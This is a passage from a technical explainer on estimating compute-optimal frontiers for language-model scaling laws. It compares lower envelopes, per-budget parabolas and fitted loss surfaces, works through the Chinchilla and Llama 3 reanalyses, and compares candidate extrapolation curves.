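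2. Smooth each curve of training loss and interpolate between its steps, which gives a loss for any compute within the run.
3. Choose closely spaced compute values. They used 1,500, evenly spaced in log C.
4. At each value, take the lowest loss on any curve, and record the model size and number of tokens behind it.

On a plot of loss against compute, the curve for one model size touches the frontier near the compute for which that size is best and lies above it elsewhere. The envelope is therefore a series of shallow arcs, one for each size, with a bump where the next size becomes the best. Neighbouring points on the envelope usually come from the same run and share its seed and any tuning mistakes, so 1,500 readings are not 1,500 independent observations.

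Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, use a more cautious version for models trained on text and images. They keep a compute budget only if the curves of at least three model sizes cover it, interpolate in log compute, and never extend a curve beyond its data. Without the three-size rule, the envelope at the lowest and highest budgets might come from a single model's curve, with no other sizes to compare it to. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) also takes the minimum of smoothed and interpolated curves.

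The envelope is less dependable for estimating the best model size. From the same six sizes, Wu and colleagues got a size exponent of 0.578 with the envelope and about 0.65 with parabolas fitted at each budget. They point out that even if the two methods had agreed, neither would have independently confirmed the other, since both use the same runs.

Checkpoints from before the learning rate has decayed have inflated losses. This did little harm to the envelope in the Chinchilla experiments, because each model size had runs of four lengths, and the fully decayed end of a shorter run could beat the middle of a longer one. Every point that Hoffmann and colleagues selected for the envelope came from the last 15% of its run. They also found that a cosine schedule more than 25% longer than the run noticeably worsened the final loss.

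With only one run per size, the envelope lacks this protection. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, a small model reaches its best ratio of tokens to parameters early in the run, when the learning rate is still high, while a large model may reach it near the end. Losses at the low-compute end of the frontier are then too high, so the curve falls too steeply, as it did with the badly tuned small models in Kaplan's set-up. A forecaster can check for this by listing how far through its run each frontier point occurs. If the points come from early checkpoints, short cooldowns from those checkpoints will give usable losses.

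*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses constant-rate runs to find how long to train each model size. These runs have higher losses, but that matters little for this purpose.

### Gaps between model sizes

If no model has exactly the best size, the lowest loss is above the frontier even without noise. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, derive a result that gives the size of this error. On a surface with two power-law terms, the curvature of the isoFLOP curve at its minimum, measured against log N, is αβ times the reducible loss. Near the minimum, a model of size N therefore has an excess loss of about

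½·αβ·(ln(N/N*))²·(L* − E)

The excess is largest when the best size is halfway between two trained sizes on a logarithmic scale. If neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of s, the excess is then αβ·(ln s)²/8 of the reducible loss. With the constants behind the table, this is 3.1% for sizes a factor of four apart and 0.8% for a factor of two. The budget of 10^20 FLOPs is close to this worst case because its best size, 856 million parameters, is near the midpoint, 800 million. Without noise, the lowest loss among the trained sizes at this budget would be 0.019 nats too high.

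This error has little effect on a forecast when sizes are evenly spaced in log N and there are many budgets. With fourfold spacing, it averages about 1% of the reducible loss, and a constant percentage error scales the reducible loss without changing E or the exponent. Five budgets are too few for the error to average out, though. The effect is also larger if the developer saves compute by leaving wider gaps between the large models. The high-compute end of the frontier is then too high, so the fitted curve flattens too soon and the forecast is too high.

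One remedy is to train models of more sizes near the expected optimum. Another, which needs less compute, is to interpolate between sizes, for example with the parabolas that Czech and colleagues examine.

### The minimum of noisy losses

Taking the lowest of several noisy losses has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer trains four equally good models at one budget, and their measured losses differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. Any one of them is right on average, but the lowest of the four is too low by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The error grows with the number of runs to choose from:

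| Equally good runs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the lowest, in standard deviations | −0.56 | −0.85 | −1.03 | −1.16 |

If every budget has the same noise and the same number of near-ties, the whole frontier moves down by a constant, and so do E and the forecast. This is tolerable if the noise is small.

The frontier tilts when some compute budgets have more near-tied runs than others. Five near-equal runs at each small budget and two at each large one would lower the low-compute end by an extra 0.6 standard deviations, making the frontier too flat and the forecast too high. Adaptive searches can cause the reverse. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* warns that a method that looks for the lowest loss may cluster its runs at the highest compute, leaving the lower scales too sparse for a good fit. Having more runs to choose from at the highest compute also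 lowers that end of the frontier.

Even a perfectly regular grid has some tilt, because isoFLOP curves become shallower as the reducible loss shrinks. On the loss surface used for the table, a model can be too large or too small by a factor of 1.9 at 10^20 FLOPs, and 2.7 at 10^22 FLOPs, before its loss is one standard deviation of the noise (0.02 nats) above the minimum. With the same noise and spacing, more sizes could therefore give the lowest measured loss at the larger budget, and that loss is further below the true minimum.

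The errors from noise and from gaps between model sizes partly cancel. Over many repeats of the invented sweep, the frontier point at 10^20 FLOPs would be 0.011 nats too high on average, because the gap adds 0.019 and choosing the lower of two nearly equal noisy losses subtracts about 0.008. Adding sizes shrinks the error from gaps but increases the error from noise, so a developer who adds sizes should also deal with the noise.

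One way to reduce the error from near-ties is to average repeated runs of each size before taking the minimum. Averaging four seeds per size halves both the standard deviation of the loss and this error. *Scaling Collapse* averages its loss curves over five seeds before it extracts the frontier. Taking the best seed instead increases the error. Barkeshli and colleagues trained three seeds for each configuration in their main experiments and reported the best loss, which on average is 0.85 standard deviations lower than a typical seed's. If small models vary more between seeds than large ones, taking the best seed also tilts the frontier.

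Retraining the winning size takes less compute. At each budget, the developer chooses the size with one set of runs, trains that size again with a new seed and records only the new loss. The new run had no part in the choice, so the selection doesn't bias its loss downward. Averaging the old and new losses would bring back half of that bias. This is a reason to repeat seeds here, although Choshen and colleagues prefer new model sizes. Their advice concerns fits that use every run, where one lucky result has limited influence.

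The insurance study combines the predictions of five seeds to reduce noise, and counts five times the compute. Multiplying compute by five leaves the exponent unchanged, but combining predictions usually lowers the loss, so extrapolating a frontier of such combinations would underestimate the loss of a single large model.

### Budgets at the edge of the size range

If the best model at a given compute budget is the smallest or largest one tried, a model outside that range might have reached a lower loss. The recorded loss is then only an upper bound on the frontier, apart from noise. This happens most often at the highest budgets, where each additional model takes a lot of compute to train.

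In the table, 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs are both edge budgets. The winning sizes there happen to be close to the true best ones. If the developer had not trained the 6.4-billion-parameter model, the lowest loss at 10^22 FLOPs would have been 2.190, or 0.05 above the frontier, but the minima would still have looked like a smooth, flattening curve.

This affects forecasts made by fitting a saturating power law by least squares. At 10^24 FLOPs, the true loss on this surface is 1.96, and a fit to all five frontier points in the table forecasts 1.97. Without the 6.4-billion-parameter model, the forecast is 2.00. Dropping both edge budgets instead leaves three points, and a curve through them gives 2.02.

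Discarding edge points is therefore a poor remedy when few points remain, because it shortens the range of the fit and magnifies the effect of errors in the remaining points. The full set did best here partly by luck, since the two edge sizes were nearly right. It is safer to choose sizes that extend well past the true best size on both sides at every budget, or to train one more size when the smallest or largest model has the lowest loss. If neither is possible, the fit should leave out the budgets where an edge model was best, provided enough interior points remain. *Scaling Collapse* drops the points from its smallest and largest models when it fits the best training length for each size.

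### A test with a known answer

The true frontier for language models is unknown, so testing the envelope requires a simpler problem. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) study a linear model with an adjustable number of parameters, trained on unlimited fresh examples. The model is simple enough for them to derive the frontier's exponent mathematically.

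They trained 13 sizes, from 200 to 12,800 parameters, took the lowest loss across sizes at each of many budgets, and fitted a power law. The fitted exponent was 0.515, while the theory predicts 0.5. In another version of the problem, the fitted exponent was 0.648 and the predicted one was 0.643. These are good results, but if the fitted curve is right where the data end, using 0.515 instead of 0.5 makes the predicted loss 10% too low after a thousandfold extrapolation.

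The best model size was harder to recover. Narrowing the range of compute in the fit from 10^6–10^8 to 2×10^6–5×10^7 FLOPs changed the size exponent from 0.51 to 0.58. The theoretical value is again 0.5.

Paquette and colleagues also applied the procedure to loss curves without seed noise, which they calculated from their theory for model sizes only 5% apart. As they moved a narrow window from low to high compute, the loss exponent drifted from 0.440 to 0.413 and the size exponent from 0.450 to 0.575. This drift occurs mostly because the frontier of small models bends before it settles into its final power law, not because of noise or gaps between sizes. Correctly done fits over different compute ranges can therefore give different exponents.

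Because their curves were calculated, they could also use a method similar to the convex hull. They found the straight line that touches the loss curves of two neighbouring model sizes, and used the points of contact to measure how the best size grows. They caution that this may not work on the noisy curves of real training runs.

The test is easier than a language-model forecast in one important respect, because the loss in this problem has no irreducible part for the fit to separate from the slope.

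### The Chinchilla runs in nine bins

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the model sizes, token counts and losses of 245 Chinchilla runs. Zhao and Ren divide these runs into nine bins of equal width in log compute. They use the bins to test choices of model size but do not fit a loss curve to the lowest losses.

In their test, Zhao and Ren treat the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters as pilots. A power-law surface fitted to all the pilots gives a size exponent of 0.67. In the four highest-compute bins, the run closest to the resulting frontier has a loss that is on average 0.091 nats above the best available. When they drop the 16 pilots with losses above 3.15, most of which they take to be short runs, the size exponent falls to 0.56 and the average gap to 0.039 nats.

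A lower envelope would exclude many of those 16 runs without a threshold, because a bad run has no effect if its bin contains a better one. This is its main advantage over a surface fitted to every run. The advantage disappears in the lowest-compute bins if all their runs are short or badly tuned, and those bins strongly influence the fitted slope.

The gap is still 0.035 nats when Zhao and Ren fit the surface to runs of all sizes, again leaving out those above 3.15. Some of this probably comes from the bins, since runs in the same bin use different amounts of compute and the best one may simply have used more.

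### Choosing the range of budgets

Barkeshli and colleagues estimated the frontier differently from the same Chinchilla data. They trained a small neural network to predict loss from N and D, evaluated it on a fine grid and took the minimum predicted loss at each compute budget. The fine grid removed the gaps between model sizes, but in almost all of their experiments they still had to cut off the lowest and highest budgets by hand, either because the predictions looked odd there or because the best size was outside the range of the data.

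They report that the fitted constants were sensitive to the range of budgets in nearly every case, including the Chinchilla data, but do not say how sensitive. Their confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a similar effect in the original Chinchilla frontier, where straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the points gave different predictions.

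Cutting by hand also lets a forecaster keep adjusting the range until the forecast looks reasonable. Choosing a rule before the fit prevents this. For example, the rule could keep only compute budgets where at least three model sizes were trained and the one with the lowest loss was neither the smallest nor the largest. The forecaster can then refit without the smallest remaining budget, do the same with the largest, and report how far the forecast moves each time.

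## Finding the best model size at each compute budget with parabolas or a fitted surface

Taking the lowest measured loss bases each frontier point on a single run. The Chinchilla paper's other two methods fit a formula to many runs and find its minimum. Approach 2 fits a separate parabola at each compute budget. Approach 3 fits one loss surface L(N, D) to all the runs and minimises it at each budget. Both estimate the best model size and its loss, and that size is usually one that nobody trained.

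### A parabola at each budget

Approach 2 has four steps:

1. At each budget C, train several model sizes N on C/(6N) tokens each.
2. Plot final loss against log N and fit a parabola, L = p·(log N)² + q·log N + r.
3. Find its lowest point, at log N* = −q/(2p). The loss there, r − q²/(4p), gives the frontier point.
4. Fit a straight line to log N* against log C. Its slope is the exponent for model size, and its intercept sets the overall level.

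You need only the first three steps to forecast loss. The fourth step gives the best model size for a larger budget. Hoffmann and colleagues got a size exponent of 0.49 this way on their main dataset, 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on code.

Meta used the same method to plan its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fitting parabolas at budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs and extrapolating to 3.8×10^25, which gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The paper's printed token exponent of 0.53 and constant of 0.29 together give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, because rounding has a large effect over such a long extrapolation. Czech and colleagues recovered an exponent of 0.537 from the plotted points, which gives a token count much closer to Meta's.

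Fitting a parabola also averages noise across runs. With seven evenly spaced sizes and the minimum near the middle, the random error in the parabola's minimum loss is about 0.58 times that of a single run, so one lucky run has much less influence than it does on a lower envelope.

The range of sizes has to be wide enough to show the curve, though. Suppose the losses follow the refitted Chinchilla surface used for the simulated runs above, with the same noise of 0.02 nats. If a developer trained seven sizes between half and twice the best one at 10^21 FLOPs, the fitted parabola would open downwards about 22% of the time, and so have no minimum. If the seven sizes ranged from a quarter to four times the best one, this would almost never happen.

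*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* uses the minimum only if the parabola opens upwards, and moves any minimum that falls outside the range of trained sizes to the nearest end of that range. This prevents absurd values, but a budget whose minimum was moved has the same problem as one where the smallest or largest model had the lowest loss.

### Why the lowest point moves

An isoFLOP curve is only approximately a parabola. Let x = ln(N/N*), so that x is zero at the best size, and let R be the reducible loss there. Moving along the curve multiplies the capacity penalty by e^(−αx) and the data penalty by e^(βx). Expanding both exponentials gives a series in x. The linear terms cancel, because at the minimum α times the capacity penalty equals β times the data penalty. What remains is

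L = L* + ½·αβ·R·[x² + ((β − α)/3)·x³ + …]

The x² term is a parabola centred on the best size. The x³ term makes the curve lopsided unless α equals β. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one is centred above the true best size.

For 15 sizes spaced evenly in log N, from 1/k times the best size to k times it, the x³ term moves the minimum in ln N by about

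0.114·(α − β)·(ln k)²

With the published Chinchilla exponents (0.34 and 0.28) and k = 16, the shift is 0.052, so the estimated best model is about 5% too large and its training set about 5% too small.

This formula does not depend on the compute budget C, so every log N* shifts by the same amount as long as the grid of sizes has the same width and is centred on the best size at every budget. The line through the points keeps its slope, which gives the correct exponent, but its intercept is wrong.

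Czech and colleagues confirmed this in noise-free simulations with five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs and 15 model sizes at each. When α and β were both 0.31, parabolas recovered the correct line exactly. With the Chinchilla exponents, the slope was still exact, but the base-10 logarithm of the intercept for the number of tokens was off by 0.3% on a ±2× grid (half to twice the best size) and by 4.1% on a ±16× grid. The number of tokens came out 0.3% and 5.1% too low, respectively.

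The error in the estimated loss is much smaller. When the expansion includes the x⁴ term, the parabola's lowest point is below the true minimum by about 0.3% of the reducible loss on the ±16× grid, and by less than 0.1% on a ±8× grid. The percentage is the same at every budget, so a saturating power law fitted to these points would still have the right E and exponent.

How much this matters depends on how far apart α and β are. The published estimates that Czech and colleagues collected imply β/α ratios from 0.55, for a sparse multimodal model, to 3.37, for a protein model. For most of the text models, the ratio is much closer to 1. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are one third for language models generally, which would remove the lopsidedness. They grouped the Chinchilla runs into bins of similar compute, fitted loss against N in each bin,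 and found that the minima agreed with their prediction that N* grows as C^(1/2). They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification.

### Grids that are off centre

A developer must choose the grid before knowing the best size, so its centre will usually be somewhat wrong. Czech and colleagues simulated two versions of this mistake. In one, the grid's centre had three times the best number of tokens at every budget. In the other, the centre was right at the lowest budget and drifted to three times the best number at the highest. The table gives the resulting error in the estimated best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs, a thousandfold extrapolation.

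| Surface and grid centre | ±2× | ±4× | ±8× | ±16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, correct | −0.3% | −1.3% | −2.9% | −5.1% |
| Chinchilla, always 3× | +7.1% | +5.7% | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| Chinchilla, drifting to 3× | +11.6% | +9.8% | +6.9% | +3.1% |
| α three times β, correct | −1.7% | −6.5% | −13.9% | −23.1% |
| α three times β, always 3× | +19.2% | +14.4% | +7.0% | −2.4% |
| α three times β, drifting to 3× | +34.6% | +30.0% | +23.0% | +14.0% |

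A constant offset leaves the exponent unchanged, so the percentage error is the same at any budget. Drift changes the exponent, so the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated.

The error on the widest Chinchilla grid is only 0.2% because the off-centre grid happens to push the estimate up by about as much as the lopsided curve pulls it down. When the narrowest grid is centred on three times the best number of tokens, even the run with the fewest tokens has 1.5 times the best number, so the minimum is outside the data. The parabola still gets within about 7%, but only because the simulated losses contain no noise.

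When the losses are noisy, a wider grid reduces the random error in N* but increases the error from the lopsided Chinchilla curve. For seven sizes at 10^21 FLOPs and noise of 0.02 nats, the random error at one budget is about 13% on a centred ±4× grid and 9% on a ±8× grid. Both are larger than the error from lopsidedness, but random errors partly average out over many budgets and the error from lopsidedness does not. Grids of ±4× to ±8× seem sensible for text models, and Czech and colleagues consider that range typical of real experiments.

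### One surface for all the runs

In Approach 3, the forecaster estimates the surface's five constants, E, A, B, α and β, from the final losses of all the runs together. The formulas derived at the start then give the best size and the frontier. If a surface has no convenient formula for its minimum, the forecaster can calculate L(N, C/(6N)) for closely spaced values of N and choose the N that gives the lowest loss.

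A surface can be fitted to runs that don't share budgets, and a budget with only two or three runs still contributes. A surface also has fewer constants to fit. Parabolas at five budgets have 15 in total, not counting those of the line fitted through their minima. When Czech and colleagues simulated noisy runs with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, where neither method is biased, the allocation exponents from parabolas had about eight times the variance of those from a surface fit. This comparison favours the surface fit, because the simulated losses were generated from a surface of the same form as the one fitted.

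The optimiser that searches for the constants is the main technical risk. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar size exponents from their surface (0.46) and from parabolas (0.49), but the two methods diverged when extrapolated. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the optimal number of training tokens was 1.7 trillion according to the parabolas and 4.1 trillion according to the surface. They attributed the difference to curvature in the frontier and to a fitting loss that gave little weight to poorly fitted small runs.

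The methods disagreed because the optimiser stopped early. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale instead of about 70. The two methods' estimates of the best model size therefore agree within their uncertainty.

Starting the search from a single point is also risky. In another noisy simulation by Czech and colleagues, with very unequal exponents and a drifting grid, the largest error in the size exponent was 296% for surface fits with one random start and 716% for parabolas. A grid of starting points together with the Chinchilla paper's formulation reduced the surface-fit error to 44%, and variable projection, which searches over α and β alone, reduced it to 34%.

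### What a wrong model size costs

Czech and colleagues measure an allocation error by the compute it wastes. If a developer spends a budget C on a model of the wrong size, the wasted compute is the difference between C and the smaller budget with which a model of the best size could have reached the same loss.

On an additive power-law surface, the expansion above gives a simple estimate. The wrong size raises the reducible loss by a fraction ½·αβ·x², and the frontier's exponent, αβ/(α+β), converts that into compute. For small errors, the wasted share of the budget is therefore about

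½·(α + β)·(ln(N/N*))²

The next table uses the refitted Chinchilla constants and the full surface, since the estimate is too high for large errors.

| Model size wrong by a factor of | Increase in reducible loss | Excess loss at 10^21 FLOPs | Excess loss at 10^24 FLOPs | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.3% | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 1.8% |
| 1.6 | 1.4% | 0.007 | 0.002 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.015 | 0.004 | 16% |
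| 3 | 7.8% | 0.038 | 0.011 | 34% |

The excess loss is small because, for small errors in ln N, it is proportional to the square of the error. At 10^24 FLOPs, a model three times too large or too small has a loss only 0.011 nats above the frontier, about half the seed noise assumed in the simulated runs. A loss forecast can therefore be accurate even when the size forecast is poor.

Results from chemistry are consistent with this. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) fitted a surface to models trained on written descriptions of molecules. Using 20 tokens per parameter for every model kept the loss within 1% of the fitted optimum for budgets from 3×10^15 to 10^19 FLOPs.

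*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that isoFLOP curves became flatter as compute increased. Llama 3's developers took this as a sign that small changes in model size would matter little, and they chose 405 billion parameters instead of 402 billion. They were right about loss, since the curvature shrinks along with the reducible loss. But the estimate of wasted compute doesn't depend on C, so missing the best model size by a given factor wastes the same share of any compute budget.

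### The Llama 3 reanalysis

Nobody has trained Llama 3's largest model at several sizes to see which is best, so the cost of Meta's method has to be estimated from smaller runs. Czech and colleagues extracted the points from Meta's isoFLOP plot and fitted them with parabolas and with a surface. As noted at the start, the parabolas gave about 60% more tokens than the surface, wasting an estimated 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

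Very little of this seems to come from the lopsidedness of the curves. Llama 3's fitted exponents are nearly equal, with β/α about 0.97. In runs simulated from that surface, on a narrow grid that drifted to three times the best number of tokens, fitting parabolas wasted only 0.2% of the compute. In the same simulation, the waste was 8.0% for a model of audio and text and 10.1% for a sparse multimodal model, which both have less equal exponents.

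The researchers then removed suspect data in stages. Two filters accounted for nearly all the improvement. One dropped outliers and points that were much farther from the parabola's minimum than the nearer edge of the grid was. The other dropped every compute budget whose curve did not bend upwards clearly enough to locate a minimum. After filtering, the parabolas and the surface gave nearly identical allocations, and the wasted compute was negligible. The surface used for comparison was fitted to the unfiltered data, so only the parabolas' allocations had changed.

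The improvement was smaller for the Chinchilla runs. At 5.8×10^23 FLOPs, filtering cut the waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. On the refitted Chinchilla surface, this means the error in model size fell from a factor of about three to a little under two.

These percentages depend on the fitted surface being correct. They also leave out the cost of running the model after training. Meta's parabolas erred towards a smaller model with more training data. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so those savings might have offset some of the $1.4 million.

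### A good size forecast with a poor loss forecast

A fit can also estimate the best model size accurately but the loss inaccurately. Czech and colleagues fitted the surface to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs in several ways. Least squares gave an irreducible loss of 1.905, while a Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight, gave 1.827.

Extrapolated to 10^24 FLOPs, these two fits give best model sizes of 170 billion and 159 billion parameters, only 7% apart. Their loss forecasts, 2.01 and 1.96, differ by 0.044 nats before rounding. That is about four times the increase in loss from training a model three times too large at that budget. Accurate estimates of E and the frontier's exponent therefore matter more for forecasting loss than an accurate estimate of N*.

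### When the surface has the wrong form

The Chinchilla surface assumes that the two penalties are power laws and that they add. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that this formula has little theoretical support, and they found that it often fits significantly worse than a small neural network or another general-purpose regression method. They also fitted loss against N separately for each dataset size, letting the exponent differ between sizes. The Chinchilla formula requires the same exponent at every dataset size, so a forecaster with enough runs can use such fits to test it.

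Runs far from the frontier can be especially harmful to the fit. The additive surface predicts that loss rises without limit for extremely small or extremely undertrained models, whereas *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a surface whose isoFLOP curves have a similar U shape near the minimum but level off at a ceiling on both sides. If real losses level off this way, fitting an additive surface to extreme runs distorts its constants, and therefore its estimate of the minimum.

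In the Chinchilla data, the form seems to fail badly only for runs with very few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The 16 high-loss runs in Zhao and Ren's test showed that milder cases matter too. A forecaster can limit the problem by fitting only runs within a set distance of the estimated best size, then checking how much the forecast changes when that distance changes.

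Fitting a surface with the wrong form also hides any bend in the frontier. An additive power-law surface always gives a saturating power law for the loss and a straight line for log N* against log C. Hoffmann and colleagues found that log N* curved downwards at high budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size of large models. A surface with terms that couple N and D can produce other shapes.

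If the forecaster calculates frontier points from an additive surface and then fits several curves to them, the saturating power law will therefore fit perfectly, whatever the original runs looked like. Points used to compare candidate curves should instead come from separate parabolas or from the lowest measured losses.

### Choosing a method and checking the fit

Parabolas work well when the experiment has matched compute budgets, six or more model sizes at each, and minima well inside the grid. They make no assumption about how the frontier changes with compute, so they are useful for studying that change. A surface works better when budgets are scattered, when the largest budgets have only a few runs, or when the target model will be deliberately overtrained. With enough data, fitting both takes little extra work. If the two disagree, the forecaster should check for a faulty grid or an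 unfinished optimisation before adopting a more complicated surface.

Three checks help with parabolas:

- Test whether each curve bends upwards by clearly more than the noise.
- Plot the distance between each minimum and the centre of its grid against log C. A constant distance mostly affects the intercept, while a trend also affects the exponent.
- Refit without the smallest and largest sizes. If the minima all move in the same direction, the curves are probably lopsided or the grids are off centre.

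After fitting a surface, the forecaster should plot its residuals (measured loss minus fitted loss) against compute and against tokens per parameter. Residuals that curve with tokens per parameter suggest that the surface has the wrong shape across model sizes. A trend with compute is more worrying for a loss forecast. If residuals near the frontier are mostly positive at the highest budgets, the surface already underestimates loss there and will probably underestimate it for a larger model too.

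A residual plot can look good even when the fit is wrong. The constants printed in the Chinchilla paper left residuals that were not centred on zero. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. With the unrounded constants, the residuals looked almost as good as those from their own refit, but the optimiser had stopped early and the extrapolated model size was still wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had already tried a grid of starting points, so that precaution is not enough. Their search ended too soon because they averaged the fitting loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss too small for their optimiser's settings. A forecaster can check for early stopping by continuing from the best fit with a stricter stopping rule and seeing whether the fitting loss falls further.

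## The curves that can be fitted to the frontier

Most formulas used to extrapolate frontier points extend the saturating power law, E + A·C^(−α), and differ mainly in how the local exponent changes with compute.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) labels the older curves M1 to M4. M1 is the pure power law and M2 the saturating one. M3 shifts the power law sideways, and M4, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds an upper limit on the loss. The paper also proposes its own curve, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), which smoothly joins several power laws. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends BNSL to several inputs at once and calls the result UNSL. The second-order power law appears in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to predict the effects of a robot's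 actions.

| Curve | Formula | Constants | Local exponent | Loss as C grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law (M1) | L = A·C^(−α) | 2 | α | 0 |
| Saturating power law (M2) | L = E + A·C^(−α) | 3 | α | E |
| Second-order power law | L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C) | 4 | 2γ ln C − α | E if γ > 0, infinite if γ < 0 |
| M4 | (L − E)/(L0 − L)^κ = A·C^(−α) | 5, or 4 if L0 is known | α/(1 + κ(L − E)/(L0 − L)) | E |
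| BNSL with n breaks | L = E + P, where P = A·C^(−c0) × (1 + u1)^(−c1·f1) × … × (1 + un)^(−cn·fn) | 3 + 3n | c0 + c1·u1/(1 + u1) + … + cn·un/(1 + un) | E if c0 + c1 + … + cn > 0 |
| UNSL in compute alone | L = E + 1/(1/P + 1/M) | 4 + 3n | BNSL's exponent × (1 − (L − E)/M) | as for BNSL, but never above E + M |

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and M is an upper limit on the reducible loss. Each u stands for (C/d)^(1/f), where d is the compute at which a break occurs and f sets how gradual the break is. The last row is a reduced version of UNSL.

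Every curve listed below M2 reduces to M2, the saturating power law, for some setting of its constants, such as γ = 0 or κ = 0. These curves therefore always fit the same points at least as well as M2, even if they don't extrapolate better.

### Pure and saturating power laws

A pure power law cannot level off, so it eventually predicts a loss below the entropy of the text. Researchers still use it over limited ranges. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, fits one to the minima of isoFLOP curves to compare kinds of language model.

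As a saturating power law levels off, each tenfold increase in compute must remove the same fraction of the reducible loss, so the drops in total loss shrink by a constant ratio. A forecaster can check for this pattern without knowing E. On the true frontier behind the simulated runs above, the four tenfold steps from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs lower the loss by 0.564, 0.373, 0.248 and 0.164 nats, and each drop is about 66% of the one before. In practice the check is rough, because noise of 0.02 nats in each loss gives the last drop an error of about 17%.

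The two laws are hard to tell apart over a few orders of magnitude. A blog post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, puts Kaplan's and Chinchilla's published results into comparable form:

Kaplan: L = 26.387·C^(−0.05)

Chinchilla: L = 1.69 + 514.5·C^(−0.156) + 560.2·C^(−0.1512)

The second formula has two terms because the post calculates the capacity and data penalties separately, with rounded exponents. The two terms decay at almost the same rate, so the curve is very nearly a saturating power law.

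| Compute (FLOPs) | Kaplan, pure | Chinchilla, saturating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.32 | 3.55 | −0.23 |
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | −0.04 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 | +0.03 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.34 | +0.01 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 | −0.05 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 | −0.25 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 | −0.48 |

Between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOPs, the curves stay within 0.05 nats of each other. By 10^24 FLOPs they differ by 0.25 nats, and the pure law has fallen below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, which it crosses at about 7×10^23. The curves also separate below 10^19, so small runs help distinguish them if they are well tuned.

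The post's author adjusted some terms to put both curves on one plot, which partly explains why their heights match closely. The match in slope is more informative. Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.154 applies to the reducible loss, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applies to the total loss. On a plot of log total loss, the Chinchilla curve has a slope of 0.067 at 10^19 and 0.032 at 10^22, with an average of 0.049 in between. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also reports that a pure power law fitted to the Chinchilla results has an exponent of about 0.05. The two exponents are therefore consistent, even though the curves give conflicting forecasts.

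### The second-order power law

Taking logs of the second-order formula gives

ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C − γ(ln C)²

so the log of the reducible loss is a parabola in log compute. Its slope is

α − 2γ ln C

so the local exponent is 2γ ln C − α. With each tenfold increase in compute, the exponent changes by 4.6γ. If γ is positive, the reducible loss falls faster and faster, eventually faster than any power law. If γ is negative, it falls more and more slowly.

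A parabola also has a turning point. The slope is zero where ln C = α/(2γ), or

C = exp(α/(2γ))

When γ is positive, the turning point is the highest point of the curve, and the formula predicts that loss rises with compute at smaller budgets. This is harmless as long as all the runs use much more compute than the turning point. The real-robot curve in *RoboJEPA*, for instance, turns at about 9×10^17 FLOPs, and the smallest run used 2×10^19. When γ is negative, the turning point is the lowest point of the curve and lies at high compute. Beyond it, the formula predicts that more compute makes the best model worse, and the curve never falls to its own E.

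The constants are easier to read if the forecaster measures compute relative to some budget C0 in the middle of the data:

L = E + R0·(C/C0)^(−a − γ ln(C/C0))

R0 is then the reducible loss at C0, a is the local exponent at C0, and γ is unchanged. In the original version, α is the slope extrapolated down to a budget of one FLOP, which has no practical meaning.

The sign of γ depends heavily on E, because a forecaster sees only the total loss, not the reducible loss. The next table shows this dependence with three curves. The first is the true frontier behind the simulated runs, a saturating power law with a floor of 1.817 and an exponent of 0.178. The other two are second-order curves with floors of 1.95 and 1.60 that meet the first at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs.

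| Compute (FLOPs) | Saturating, E = 1.817 | Second-order, E = 1.95 | Second-order, E = 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.489 | 3.489 | 3.489 |
| 10^19 | 2.925 | 2.939 | 2.921 |
| 10^20 | 2.552 | 2.552 | 2.552 |
| 10^21 | 2.304 | 2.298 | 2.307 |
| 10^22 | 2.140 | 2.140 | 2.140 |
| 10^24 | 1.959 | 1.999 | 1.945 |
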